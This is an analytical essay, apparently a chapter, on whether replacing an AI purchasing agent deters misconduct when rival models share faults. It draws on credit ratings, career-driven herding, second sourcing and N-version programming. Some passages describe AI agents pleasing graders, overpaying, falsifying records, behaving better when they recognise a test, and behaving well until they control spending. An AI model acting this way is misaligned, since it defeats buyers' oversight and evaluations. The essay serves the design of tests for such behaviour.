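Issuers can also exploit differences between agencies by getting several ratings and publishing only the most favourable. In a model that Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published in 2009, this inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Each rating may be right on average, but the highest of several tends to be too high, and investors who take it at face value will overpay. The more complex the security, the more the agencies' ratings differ and the more the issuer gains by shopping around.

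A simple calculation shows how this depends on similarity. If the agencies' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r, the best of n ratings is too high by an average of

cₙσ√(1 − r)

where cₙ is about 0.56 for two agencies, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. The table gives the result in rating steps when σ is one step.

| Agencies the issuer can ask | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
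|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0 |

If the agencies were identical, clients would gain nothing by shopping among them, but investors would be more exposed to shared mistakes. The chance that all three agencies rate a bond at least one step too high is 0.4% if they are independent and 16% if they are identical. Investors in mortgage securities could have been hurt by both shopping and shared mistakes, because agencies that all underestimate a fall in house prices can still disagree enough about a particular pool of loans to make shopping worthwhile.

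Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an agency can sell a good rating for a security it believes is bad, which earns the fee but may damage its reputation if the security fails. Inflating ratings becomes more tempting when more investors trust them without checking. A second agency can make matters worse, because an issuer that gets a bad rating from one can buy a good rating from the other.

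Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain what happened to corporate ratings as Fitch grew. Becker and Milbourn note that Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't hide their opinions. The issuer of a mortgage security could do so by withholding the information an agency needed to rate it.

### Evidence that competition did no harm

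Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and reached a different conclusion. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The disagreement is largely about why Fitch did better in some industries, which is hard to settle because its market share was not randomly assigned.

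Which competitor gains market share may matter too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient, so its larger rivals did not simply copy it. The study also found that stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

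Becker and Milbourn cite two cases in which competition helped. One study found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began competing with A.M. Best, which had dominated that business. Another found that competition improved the work of equity analysts, who advise on shares. Investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and find out fairly soon whether a forecast was right. Corporate bonds, however, may take ten or twenty years to mature, and the company being rated pays for the rating. Competition seems more likely to improve quality when the people who pay want accurate work and can recognise it.

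### The reforms and the market since

In 2006 Congress passed a law that replaced the SEC's informal approach with a formal registration process. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules and created an office at the SEC to examine every registered rating agency each year. Rating agencies must now publish performance statistics and explain their methods, and staff with a role in sales may not help set ratings.

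The rules have not ended the conflicts of interest or the lapses. Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examiners found one large agency and five smaller ones failing to follow their own rating methods. The SEC (2025) reported in a staff report on a later round of examinations that a senior employee at one agency had taken part in both sales and ratings. Issuers still pay for most ratings. The law also forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the rating methods, so it can check whether an agency follows its own methods but can't order three agencies to use different ones.

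Some reforms aimed to widen the choice of agencies. A European issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market, and must document its decision if it doesn't choose one. The rule has had little visible effect on overall market shares. The table combines the SEC's figures for the end of 2023 with figures based on 2024 revenue from the *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

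| Agency | US, all outstanding ratings | US, asset-backed securities | EU, revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 50.0% | 20.2% | 50.4% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 19.5% | 11.8% |
| All others | 5.8% | 32.8% | 8.1% |

In the US, the three largest agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.15% at the end of 2023, despite a historic failure and sixteen years of reform. New entrants still face high barriers. Some come from the reforms themselves, since a small agency has to spread the cost of compliance over fewer clients. Egan-Jones lost its right to rate government debt and asset-backed securities more than a decade ago and has applied to regain it. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the necessary financial and managerial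 resources.

Mortgage securities are the main exception. In 2023, DBRS rated 44% of new American mortgage securities by value and Kroll, an agency founded after the crisis, rated 41%, compared with 11% for S&P and 7% for Moody's. More than one agency usually rates each deal. *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Kroll rated the most in 2025. Issuers therefore do move to other agencies, at least in the market where the old ones failed most badly.

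It is less clear that clients switched agencies in search of accuracy. American insurance regulators compared the private ratings that agencies gave to insurers' investments with their own assessments. A press report in the *ESMA public response annex* says that smaller agencies such as Kroll rated these investments about three steps higher than the regulators did, and larger ones such as Fitch about two steps higher. The regulators could be too strict, but that doesn't explain why the smaller agencies gave higher ratings than the larger ones. An insurer can hold less capital if its investments are rated higher, so even the investor may want a generous rating here.

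After the crisis, the same regulators stopped relying on agencies' ratings for insurers' mortgage securities and set up a separate process to assess those securities. They could do this because they wrote the rules that had required the ratings.

### What carries over to AI agents

The agencies' shared blind spot is much like a fault that AI models pick up from overlapping training text, such as favouring well-known carton makers. In both cases, a second opinion adds less than you would expect from the number of firms.

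The manufacturer has an advantage over bond investors because it can find out within weeks whether an agent overpaid for cartons, and it can test a rival agent on the same orders. The advantage is smaller for rare misconduct, such as falsifying a record, which could go unnoticed for as long as a bad rating.

Shared incentives also affect AI agents, though they work differently. Issuers who wanted high grades paid the agencies' fees, so each agency had a reason to be generous even without copying the others. Professionals whose clients compare them with one another may have a further reason to copy. AI models share an incentive to please the grader, and hiring a new agent may not remove it.

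The market shares ESMA reports give a concentration index of about 3,570, equivalent to 2.8 equal-sized agencies, which is close to the earlier result for business spending on AI models. But the AI market is much less settled, and no general rule obliges a firm to use a particular developer's model. AI suppliers would be harder to avoid if insurers or large customers started requiring agents from a short list of approved developers, as investment guidelines do with rating agencies.

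The issuer-pays conflict doesn't arise when the manufacturer chooses its own purchasing agent, pays for it and bears the loss when the agent overpays. But it could arise inside the firm if each plant manager chose an agent and head office paid for the cartons. Managers might prefer agents that approve their favourite suppliers without argument, and vendors would then compete to offer agreeable agents. More vendors would not help head office, and easier switching could make the problem worse. The conflict also arises when a company chooses the AI system that screens job applicants or decides insurance claims, because the applicants and claimants can't replace it.

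Audits carry the same risk. Suppose the manufacturer's contract lets it dismiss a vendor whose agent overpays by more than 2%, and the vendor chooses the auditor. The agent actually overpays by 2.5%, and auditors' estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single auditor would clear the agent 31% of the time. If the vendor could commission three independent audits and submit only the best, the agent would pass 67% of the time. If all three auditors used the same AI model and made identical errors, the agent would again pass 31% of the time, but the manufacturer would learn nothing by paying for a second audit. It would do better to choose the auditor itself and require the vendor to disclose every audit.

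## Why do professionals who are judged against each other copy each other?

People whose employers compare them with others in the same job may end up alike for a different reason than the rating agencies did. An unusual decision can put a career at more risk than a conventional one. If this is why they end up alike, the threat of dismissal can make candidates more similar, which makes dismissal less useful.

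### Why agreement can look like ability

Scharfstein and Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who worry about what future employers will think of them.

In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Some managers are able and others are not, but nobody knows which, including the managers. Each manager privately receives a signal that the investment is good or bad. An able manager's signal is usually right, while a poor manager's is noise. Two able managers also tend to receive the same signal, even when it is wrong, because the same unpredictable event can mislead them both. Employers see what both managers did and how the investment turned out, then judge how able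 each manager is.

Suppose an investment is equally likely to make $10 million or lose $14 million, and half of all managers are able. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and a poor manager's is right half the time. Two able managers always receive the same signal.

The first manager receives a good signal, which raises the chance of success to 65% and the expected profit to $1.6 million, and invests. The second manager sees this but has received a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the chance of success is back to 50% and investing would lose $2 million on average. The second manager ought to decline. But if employers assume that each manager followed their own signal, they will put these chances on the second manager being able:

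| Second manager's choice | If it turns out right | If it turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Opposite to the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alongside another manager does much less damage than being wrong alone. Since the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail, copying leaves the employer's estimate of the second manager at 56% on average, compared with 33% for declining. The second manager therefore invests, and the employer bears the expected loss of $2 million. Employers who realize this will learn nothing from the second manager's decision and will leave their estimate at 50%, which is still better for the manager than 33%.

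Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed, in a comment on the paper, that this result does not generally require able managers' signals to be correlated, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. If the signals in the example were independent, the second manager would be exactly indifferent between copying and declining, and slightly better odds would make copying the better choice for the manager again. If the initial chance of success were 55%, the second manager could expect an average of 47% from copying and 43% from declining, even though investing would still lose $800,000 on average. Ottaviani and Sørensen also showed that in a long enough line of managers, copying is certain to start eventually.

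Other theories predict that some professionals will depart from the crowd. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) describes one in which young managers know how good their information is and take excessively bold positions to show their confidence. In another, average managers prefer the conventional choice because it lowers their risk of dismissal, while very good or very bad managers may prefer to gamble.

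### What happens to people who stand out

To find out which of these happens in practice, Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 people who were each the sole manager of a mutual fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if the manager lost the fund and then either disappeared from industry records or managed less money. That happened in 15.5% of cases each year.

Poor results raised the risk of termination more for younger managers. Trailing by ten percentage points raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager aged 44, the average age, and by about 14 for one aged 34. Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether, among managers with the same results, those who made unusual choices were more likely to be terminated. One of their measures was how far a fund's mix of industries differed from that of similar funds. The table shows how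 much a typical increase in that difference (one standard deviation) added to the chance of termination.

| Manager's age | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 45 | 2.7 points | 0.4 points |

The increases for managers who beat the market are small enough to be due to chance, but the penalty for standing out and failing is large compared with an average risk of 15.5%. Young managers behaved as if they knew about this penalty. Managers ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm, and their funds' risk levels were closer to the norm by similar amounts.

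A fund company may punish an unusual portfolio for reasons other than doubts about the manager's ability. It has told investors to expect a certain style, and they may object to a departure from it even if it makes money. Jeff Vinik's Magellan fund at Fidelity beat 80% of growth funds in 1995, but he left the next year after press criticism of large holdings in technology shares and a later move into cash and bonds. Such penalties give young managers a reason to conform whatever the employer's motive, but they don't prove that employers take disagreement as a sign of low ability.

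Evidence on security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, supports the same conclusion. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even when accuracy was the same, over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often. Marcelino's (2015) master's thesis, which used data on roughly 18,500 analysts from 1983 to 2013, also found that bold analysts were more likely to leave, but that the effect shrank after 2003, by which time regulators had tightened the rules on Wall Street research.

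Studies of analysts often count someone as terminated when their forecasts stop appearing in the main industry database, which can mistake a voluntary move for a dismissal. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) traced 2,124 analysts who left that database between 2007 and 2016, apparently by choice, and found that about a quarter had joined investment firms. Those analysts had been at least as accurate as their peers. Some of the bold analysts who disappeared from the database may therefore have found better jobs. This is probably a smaller problem for Hong and colleagues' study, because such moves seem to have become more common since.

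Employers also reward optimism, not only conformity. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to move to better jobs, again at the same level of accuracy. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. A firm that profits from its analysts' optimism has little reason to dismiss them when their forecasts turn out to be too high.

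### Copying, or reading the same news?

Two analysts may publish the same forecast because they read the same company report. A later analyst may also reasonably follow an earlier one because the earlier forecast contains information. Economists call this statistical herding, and it happens even among people investing their own money, who have no employer to impress. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that in some simple cases, statistical herding leads to the same decisions as copying for the sake of reputation.

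Researchers therefore compare people who have more to fear with people who have less. Young analysts stay closer to the consensus than older ones, a difference that shared news alone shouldn't produce. But young analysts may also know less, in which case relying on others is reasonable. A lack of knowledge less easily explains why bold analysts are penalized more than equally accurate ones who stay near the consensus. However, a few years of forecasts measure accuracy poorly, and an employer may have seen signs of bad judgement that the forecasts don't reveal.

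*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones and contained more of the analyst's private information. Analysts with more experience and a better record were also more likely to be bold. Good analysts may feel free to be bold, so these findings don't show that a nervous beginner would become more accurate by ignoring the consensus. But they suggest that clients lose information when analysts conform.

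Most of the similarity between AI models can be explained without this kind of copying. A purchasing agent that never sees another firm's orders can't imitate them, so if it favours the same carton makers as other agents, overlapping training text is a more likely cause. The manufacturer can also test for copying in a way that is nearly impossible with people, by giving an agent the same 200 orders twice, once with a note of what another agent chose and once without. If the agent's choices move towards the other agent's when it sees the note, it is following that agent. The manufacturer could then add a warning that it will compare the two agents' results, to see whether this makes the agent follow more closely.

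### How comparison hides a shared fault

Employers have a good reason to compare people who do the same job. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. If m is the effect of market prices on two agents' costs, w is what each agent wastes and e is each agent's own luck, the difference between their costs is

(m + w₁ + e₁) − (m + w₂ + e₂) = (w₁ − w₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Comparing agents removes the market effect, so the firm no longer blames an agent for a general rise in carton prices. It can also make misconduct much easier to see. Suppose market prices typically move costs by 15% of the budget and each agent's own luck moves them by 3%. If an agent wastes 20% of its budget, the waste is only 1.3 times the usual variation when the firm looks at that agent alone, but 4.7 times when the firm compares it with an honest agent.

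Any waste that the agents have in common drops out too. Here each of two agents has a budget of $500,000, and luck plays no part:

| Agent A wastes | Agent B wastes | Difference between them | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | 20% | $0 | $200,000 |

The comparison gives the same result whether both agents waste a fifth of their budgets or neither wastes anything. A shared disposition is enough to cause this, even without collusion.

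Similarity therefore weakens deterrence by making misconduct harder to catch, an effect the earlier condition left out. In the model of partly similar candidates, when one agent is bad, the other is good with probability (1 − ρ)(1 − p). If the firm can catch misconduct only by comparing agents, this is also q, the chance of catching it. With p = 0.2, W = 10 and δ = 0.9, the largest gain that the threat of dismissal can deter falls from 72 at ρ = 0 to 36 at ρ = 0.5, and to about 7 at ρ = 0.9. An agent may value its post highly and still face little risk of dismissal, because the other agent is misbehaving in the same way.

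Comparison can also discourage an agent from using its own information, even when doing so would make it better than its peers. Suppose the firm dismisses any agent whose costs exceed the other's by more than 5% of the budget. An agent that uses its own information spends less than the other by an average of 2% of the budget, with a standard deviation of 6%. It will break the rule about 12% of the time, while an agent that copies all of the other's orders never will.

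AI training can fail to correct shared faults for the same reason. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, compares a model's attempts at a task only with one another. If every attempt in the group overpays by the same amount, none scores below the average because of it, so the training doesn't discourage overpaying. Even if the scoring penalises a habit, one that appears in 99% of attempts will at first fade about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them.

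The manufacturer can check for a shared fault by comparing the agents' spending with a standard that doesn't depend on what similar agents pay. Suppose both agents now spend 30% more on the same quantity of cartons, but the cost of paper, energy and labour explains a rise of only 10%. The agents look equally good when compared with each other, but both are paying about 18% more than those costs justify. An index of the prices other firms paid would be less useful, since those firms may have bought through similar agents.

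### Choosing the supplier that everyone else chose

The theory may apply at least as well to the people who choose AI agents as to the agents themselves, because a head of purchasing has a career and the AI purchasing agent they selected does not. Scharfstein and Stein applied their model to decisions within firms, but the career studies covered fund managers and analysts, so extending those studies' findings to buyers of AI is an inference.

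Suppose the head of purchasing can choose the best-known agent, which has a 10% chance of failing badly, or a less familiar one with an 8% chance. If the best-known agent fails, it will probably fail at many other firms too, so the head of purchasing has only a 10% chance of being fired. If the less familiar one fails, the choice looks like a personal mistake, and the chance of being fired is 40%. The overall risk of being fired is 1% with the best-known agent and 3.2% with the other, so the head of purchasing has a reason to pick the agent that is more likely to fail. People in the computer industry have long described the same incentive by saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM.

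If many firms reason this way, they will buy from the market leader even when their own trials favour a rival. Business spending on AI models is already concentrated in two developers, though better products could also explain that. A rival that loses these sales may lack the revenue to keep up, which leaves every firm with fewer alternatives. The leader's popularity also becomes poor evidence of quality. If 900 of its 1,000 business customers chose it because others had, only about 100 judged it independently.

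The leader's vendor would also have less to fear. If a firm discovered a fault, its head of purchasing could defend the choice by pointing to competitors that used the same agent and paid the same inflated prices. Firing the vendor would mean being the first to admit the mistake.

A firm can reduce this pressure by changing how it judges the decision. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers copy because employers see their choices but not the information behind them. The manufacturer could have its head of purchasing record the results of a trial, and a recommendation based on them, before learning what other firms had bought. If the agent later failed, the firm could check whether the trial had supported the choice instead of whether competitors had made the same one.

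## Does using several vendors keep the threat of replacement credible?

A firm that keeps a second AI agent ready can dismiss the first one faster and more cheaply. A second vendor therefore lowers k, the cost of replacement. It lowers ρ, the correlation of dispositions, only if its agent does not share the habit the firm wants to escape.

Suppose a bad purchasing agent costs the manufacturer $300,000 a year more than a good one, and a fifth of all agents are bad. Under the earlier model, replacing a bad agent saves an expected $240,000 × (1 − ρ) in the first year, before switching costs. Switching costs $150,000 if the manufacturer starts from nothing, but only $20,000 if it has already tested a second agent and connected it to its ordering systems.

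| ρ | Gain before switching costs | Net gain, starting from nothing | Net gain, second agent ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 |
| 0.5 | $120,000 | −$30,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.9 | $24,000 | −$126,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $0 | −$150,000 | −$20,000 |

Having the second agent ready makes an otherwise empty threat of replacement credible at ρ = 0.5, but at ρ = 1 even the cheaper switch loses money. Keeping an agent ready also costs money. If the current agent has a 20% chance of turning out bad each year, readiness is worth an average of $20,000 a year at ρ = 0.5, but only $800 at ρ = 0.9.

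Using a second vendor is worth more if the threat of replacement improves the first vendor's conduct, or if the first vendor's model might suddenly become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for 19 days in June. During an outage, even an agent with exactly the same habits could keep the orders moving.

### The theory of second sourcing

Second sourcing is when another company starts to supply what a buyer used to get from only one. The original supplier may even want this to happen. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) studies a monopolist whose customers have to pay setup costs before they can use its product. Once they have paid, the monopolist can raise its price.

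Suppose an agent is worth $200,000 a year to a firm for two years, setting it up costs $150,000, and the vendor promises to charge $120,000 a year. The firm would come out $10,000 ahead. But after setup, the vendor could charge $190,000 a year and the firm would still keep the agent, ending up $130,000 worse off than if it had never bought it. A firm that expects this won't buy. If the vendor commits to letting a competitor in later, customers can trust that prices will stay low. Farrell and Gallini found that this can raise a monopolist's profits when setup costs are large.

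A competitor that sells the same product under licence limits the price, but its product has the same faults. Similarly, a manufacturer that buys Claude from Amazon instead of Anthropic might get better terms, but the same model would be choosing its cartons.

*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government buying a new weapon from a developer. The developer knows its own costs better than the government does, and those costs fall with practice. After an initial contract, a second source bids against the developer for the remaining production. The government can also buy a different, more expensive system. Under the contracts that cost the government least, production of the new weapon stops if the developer reveals high costs, and this threat is credible.

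The manufacturer's equivalent of the more expensive system could be a team of human buyers, which the earlier calculations left out. Human buyers may cost more than a second AI agent, but they are less likely to behave like the current one, so they could make the threat of replacement credible when another AI agent would not.

Second sourcing can also weaken a supplier's incentives. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* notes that the buyer gains an option, but the current supplier expects lower profits later, which affects its behavior from the start. In the earlier example, a vendor made $70,000 a year from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer acted on only 20% of the misconduct it detected, the threat of dismissal deterred misconduct worth up to $63,000. Giving half the work to a second vendor would halve the first vendor's profit. But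 if the manufacturer then acted on 80% of the misconduct it detected, the threat would deter misconduct worth up to $126,000.

Two vendors may also cooperate against the buyer. According to *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, theory suggests that splitting production between two bidders gives them strong incentives to collude, unless they are unsure of each other's costs.

### The Great Engine War

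In the 1970s, the US Air Force depended on one company, Pratt & Whitney, for the engines in its F-15 and F-16 fighters. Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* describes two serious problems with the engine, the F100. In some conditions it stalled in a way that forced the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was particularly dangerous in the single-engine F-16. It also wore out quickly and was expensive to maintain. The problems continued because the Air Force and Pratt & Whitney could not agree on who should pay to fix them.

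General Electric, which had lost the earlier competitions, used its own money to develop a demonstration engine in 1975. The Air Force saw it as a possible alternative and as a threat it could use to get better work from Pratt & Whitney. In 1979 the Air Force began to fund a version designed to avoid the F100's main faults. Tests showed that the new engine could eliminate the stalls and last much longer. In 1984 the Air Force split its order between the two companies, and for a decade it held annual competitions to decide their shares.

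The competition was expensive to set up. *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* (Bolkcom, 2009) reports that the Defense Department spent over $376 million developing General Electric's engine and another $600 million improving Pratt & Whitney's. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the first order cost more than giving all of it to either company. But General Electric offered better warranty terms for a split order, and the Air Force expected the competition to save money later and make both companies more responsive.

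Both new engines worked as expected and arrived on schedule, without cost overruns. The savings from the competition are less clear. Bolkcom cites a later estimate of 11% to 18%, but also Pratt & Whitney's view that there was no evidence of any. The Air Force had predicted savings of $3 billion over 20 years, which *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* says is hard to confirm. But the main aim was a more reliable engine, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) concludes that the Air Force got one.

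Both the $600 million and the threat of replacement led Pratt & Whitney to improve its engine. The threat was also unusually easy to carry out, because the Air Force could move part of the next year's order to the other company without dismissing either. Camm thinks this made both companies more responsive.

A competition over engines for another fighter, the F/A-18, had two suppliers but only one design. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney both built the F404 from General Electric's blueprints, so they could compete only on cost. Analysts cited by Bolkcom say this competition did not achieve the same results as the one between independently designed engines. The two cases differed in other ways too, but the contrast is what one would expect if a second supplier lowers k and only a second design lowers ρ.

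Even with two designs, a second supplier may not pay for itself. When Congress wanted an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter, three studies in 2007 gave different estimates of how much competition would have to save to cover its cost. GAO's estimate was 10% to 12%, while the other two were 18% and about 26%, even if the companies also competed for maintenance work. All three studies forecast other benefits, including more responsive contractors. The manufacturer's decision is easier because rival AI agents already exist, so it only has to pay to test and connect one.

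### Do independent designs fail independently?

Two designs can have the same fault even if their makers never communicated. Software engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed because it affects N-version programming. In this technique, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely be wrong together.

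Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

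At least two programs failed on the same test in 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified all involved students from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these.

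The result angered some supporters of the technique. Algirdas Avizienis, who helped develop it, argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had concluded only that independence failed for this problem, not that the technique was useless. They also pointed out that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, had since found the same thing with 20 other programs.

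A second or third program can be useful even if the programs don't fail independently. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions were more reliable than one good one and cheaper in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that in Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three programs failed 19 times less often than a single program did. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

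In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on the conditions the programs ran in. As programs became more reliable, voting helped more in one dataset but less in the other. Littlewood and colleagues therefore doubted Hatton's claim that several versions would always be the better investment.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents built on models from several developers wrote programs to Knight and Leveson's specification, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs had made the same geometry mistake. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those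 pairs, both failed on exactly the same tests.

Having programs vote in threes still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. This removed faults that only one program had, but not those shared by two of the three. Eighteen programs had failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and trios containing at least two of these seem to account for nearly all the remaining failures.

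The choice of models also matters. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the style of the request made little difference. Failures overlapped much less for some pairs of models than for others, so a firm that chooses its second vendor carefully could do better than these averages.

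These experiments measured programming mistakes, and a standby agent doesn't vote with the current one. But the experiments show that a buyer can't assume products from different suppliers will have different faults.

### How many firms have a second vendor?

Many firms already pay more than one AI developer. The October payment records that Kharazian analysed imply that between 50% and about 71% of Ramp's American business customers that paid for AI paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

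These records leave out models that firms buy through a cloud company or as part of another product. They also don't show whether either vendor could take over the other's work. A firm whose programmers use Claude and whose sales staff use ChatGPT pays two vendors but may have no tested replacement for either.

### When the dispute is about the vendor's terms

A buyer with no complaint about a model's conduct may still want to leave the vendor over its usage rules. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began this way. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

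On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

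A rival vendor that accepted unrestricted use would meet the Pentagon's original demand even if its model had exactly the same dispositions as Claude. The Pentagon could confirm the vendor's terms by reading the contract, but a buyer has to test a model to discover its dispositions. Finding a vendor with different terms is therefore weak evidence that a buyer could avoid a model's bad dispositions by switching. A model trained to refuse certain tasks may also keep refusing them whatever the contract allows.

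The security argument raises a separate problem, because any vendor that runs and updates its own model can influence it. Switching to another such vendor would not remove that ability, but running a fixed copy of an open-weight model might.

### How a buyer can test the threat

The manufacturer can test whether its threat of replacement is credible by giving the current agent and the possible replacements the same tasks under the same conditions. The replacements can include a version of the current model that the manufacturer has fine-tuned. Each agent should do every task several times, since its choices may vary.

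A firm would naturally start by testing candidates on cases of past misconduct, but it has to rerun the current agent on those cases too. Suppose the current agent overpays on 10% of orders at random. If the firm collects 100 orders on which the agent overpaid and repeats them, it will overpay again on only about ten. An equally bad candidate would also overpay on about ten, so without the rerun it would appear to have fixed 90% of the problem.

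To estimate ρ for one kind of fault, the firm needs many different situations that could bring it out. For favouritism, these might involve different suppliers, plants and products. Suppose the firm tries 100 such situations and counts an agent as bad in any where it favours a supplier in more than half of its attempts:

| | Candidate is bad | Candidate is good |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent is bad | 12 | 8 |
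| Current agent is good | 8 | 72 |

Each agent is bad in 20 situations, so p = 0.2. When the current agent is bad, the candidate is also bad 60% of the time. If s is this second figure, the earlier model gives

ρ = (s − p) / (1 − p) = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

A single situation isn't enough to estimate ρ. If every candidate favours the same carton maker, the firm learns that switching won't get rid of that habit, but not how many other habits the candidates share.

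The table also shows why the firm can't rely only on past misconduct. The candidate would avoid eight of the current agent's bad habits but bring eight of its own. If all sixteen cost about the same, the firm would gain nothing by switching, even though ρ is only 0.5. So it also needs to test both agents on a random sample of ordinary orders and compare their total losses.

Suppose the firm places 10,000 orders a year worth $1,000 each. In the test, the current agent overpays by an average of $40 an order and the candidate by $25, so switching would save $150,000 a year. Those savings would cover a switching cost of $150,000 in a year, or one of $20,000 in less than two months.

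The firm also needs to test enough orders to trust the result. If the difference between the two agents typically varies by $100 from one order to the next, a test of 200 orders would give a 95% range of about $11,000 to $289,000 for the annual saving. Testing 800 orders would narrow the range to about $81,000 to $219,000. The smaller test might justify a switch that cost $10,000, but not one that cost $150,000.

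The most reliable way to measure k is to switch some of the work. The manufacturer could send a tenth of its orders to the second agent all year, as the Air Force did on a larger scale with engines. The manufacturer would learn how long the connection takes to set up, what staff have to relearn and whether the agent can handle unusual orders. If it also decides in advance how large a difference would lead it to move more work, the vendors will know what to expect.

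### What the test can miss

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose the current agent and the proposed replacement both misbehave in 20% of real cases, but the replacement recognises half of the test cases and behaves well in those, so its measured rate is 10%. If the firm compares that with the current agent's record in real work, switching will seem to halve the misconduct when it would change nothing. Testing both agents in the same way helps, but one may be better at recognising tests than the other.

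The manufacturer can make the test harder to recognise by giving live orders of every size to both the candidate and the current agent, then placing only the current agent's choices. This still won't catch an agent that behaves well until it controls the spending, so the firm should give a new agent a limited budget at first and check its orders later.

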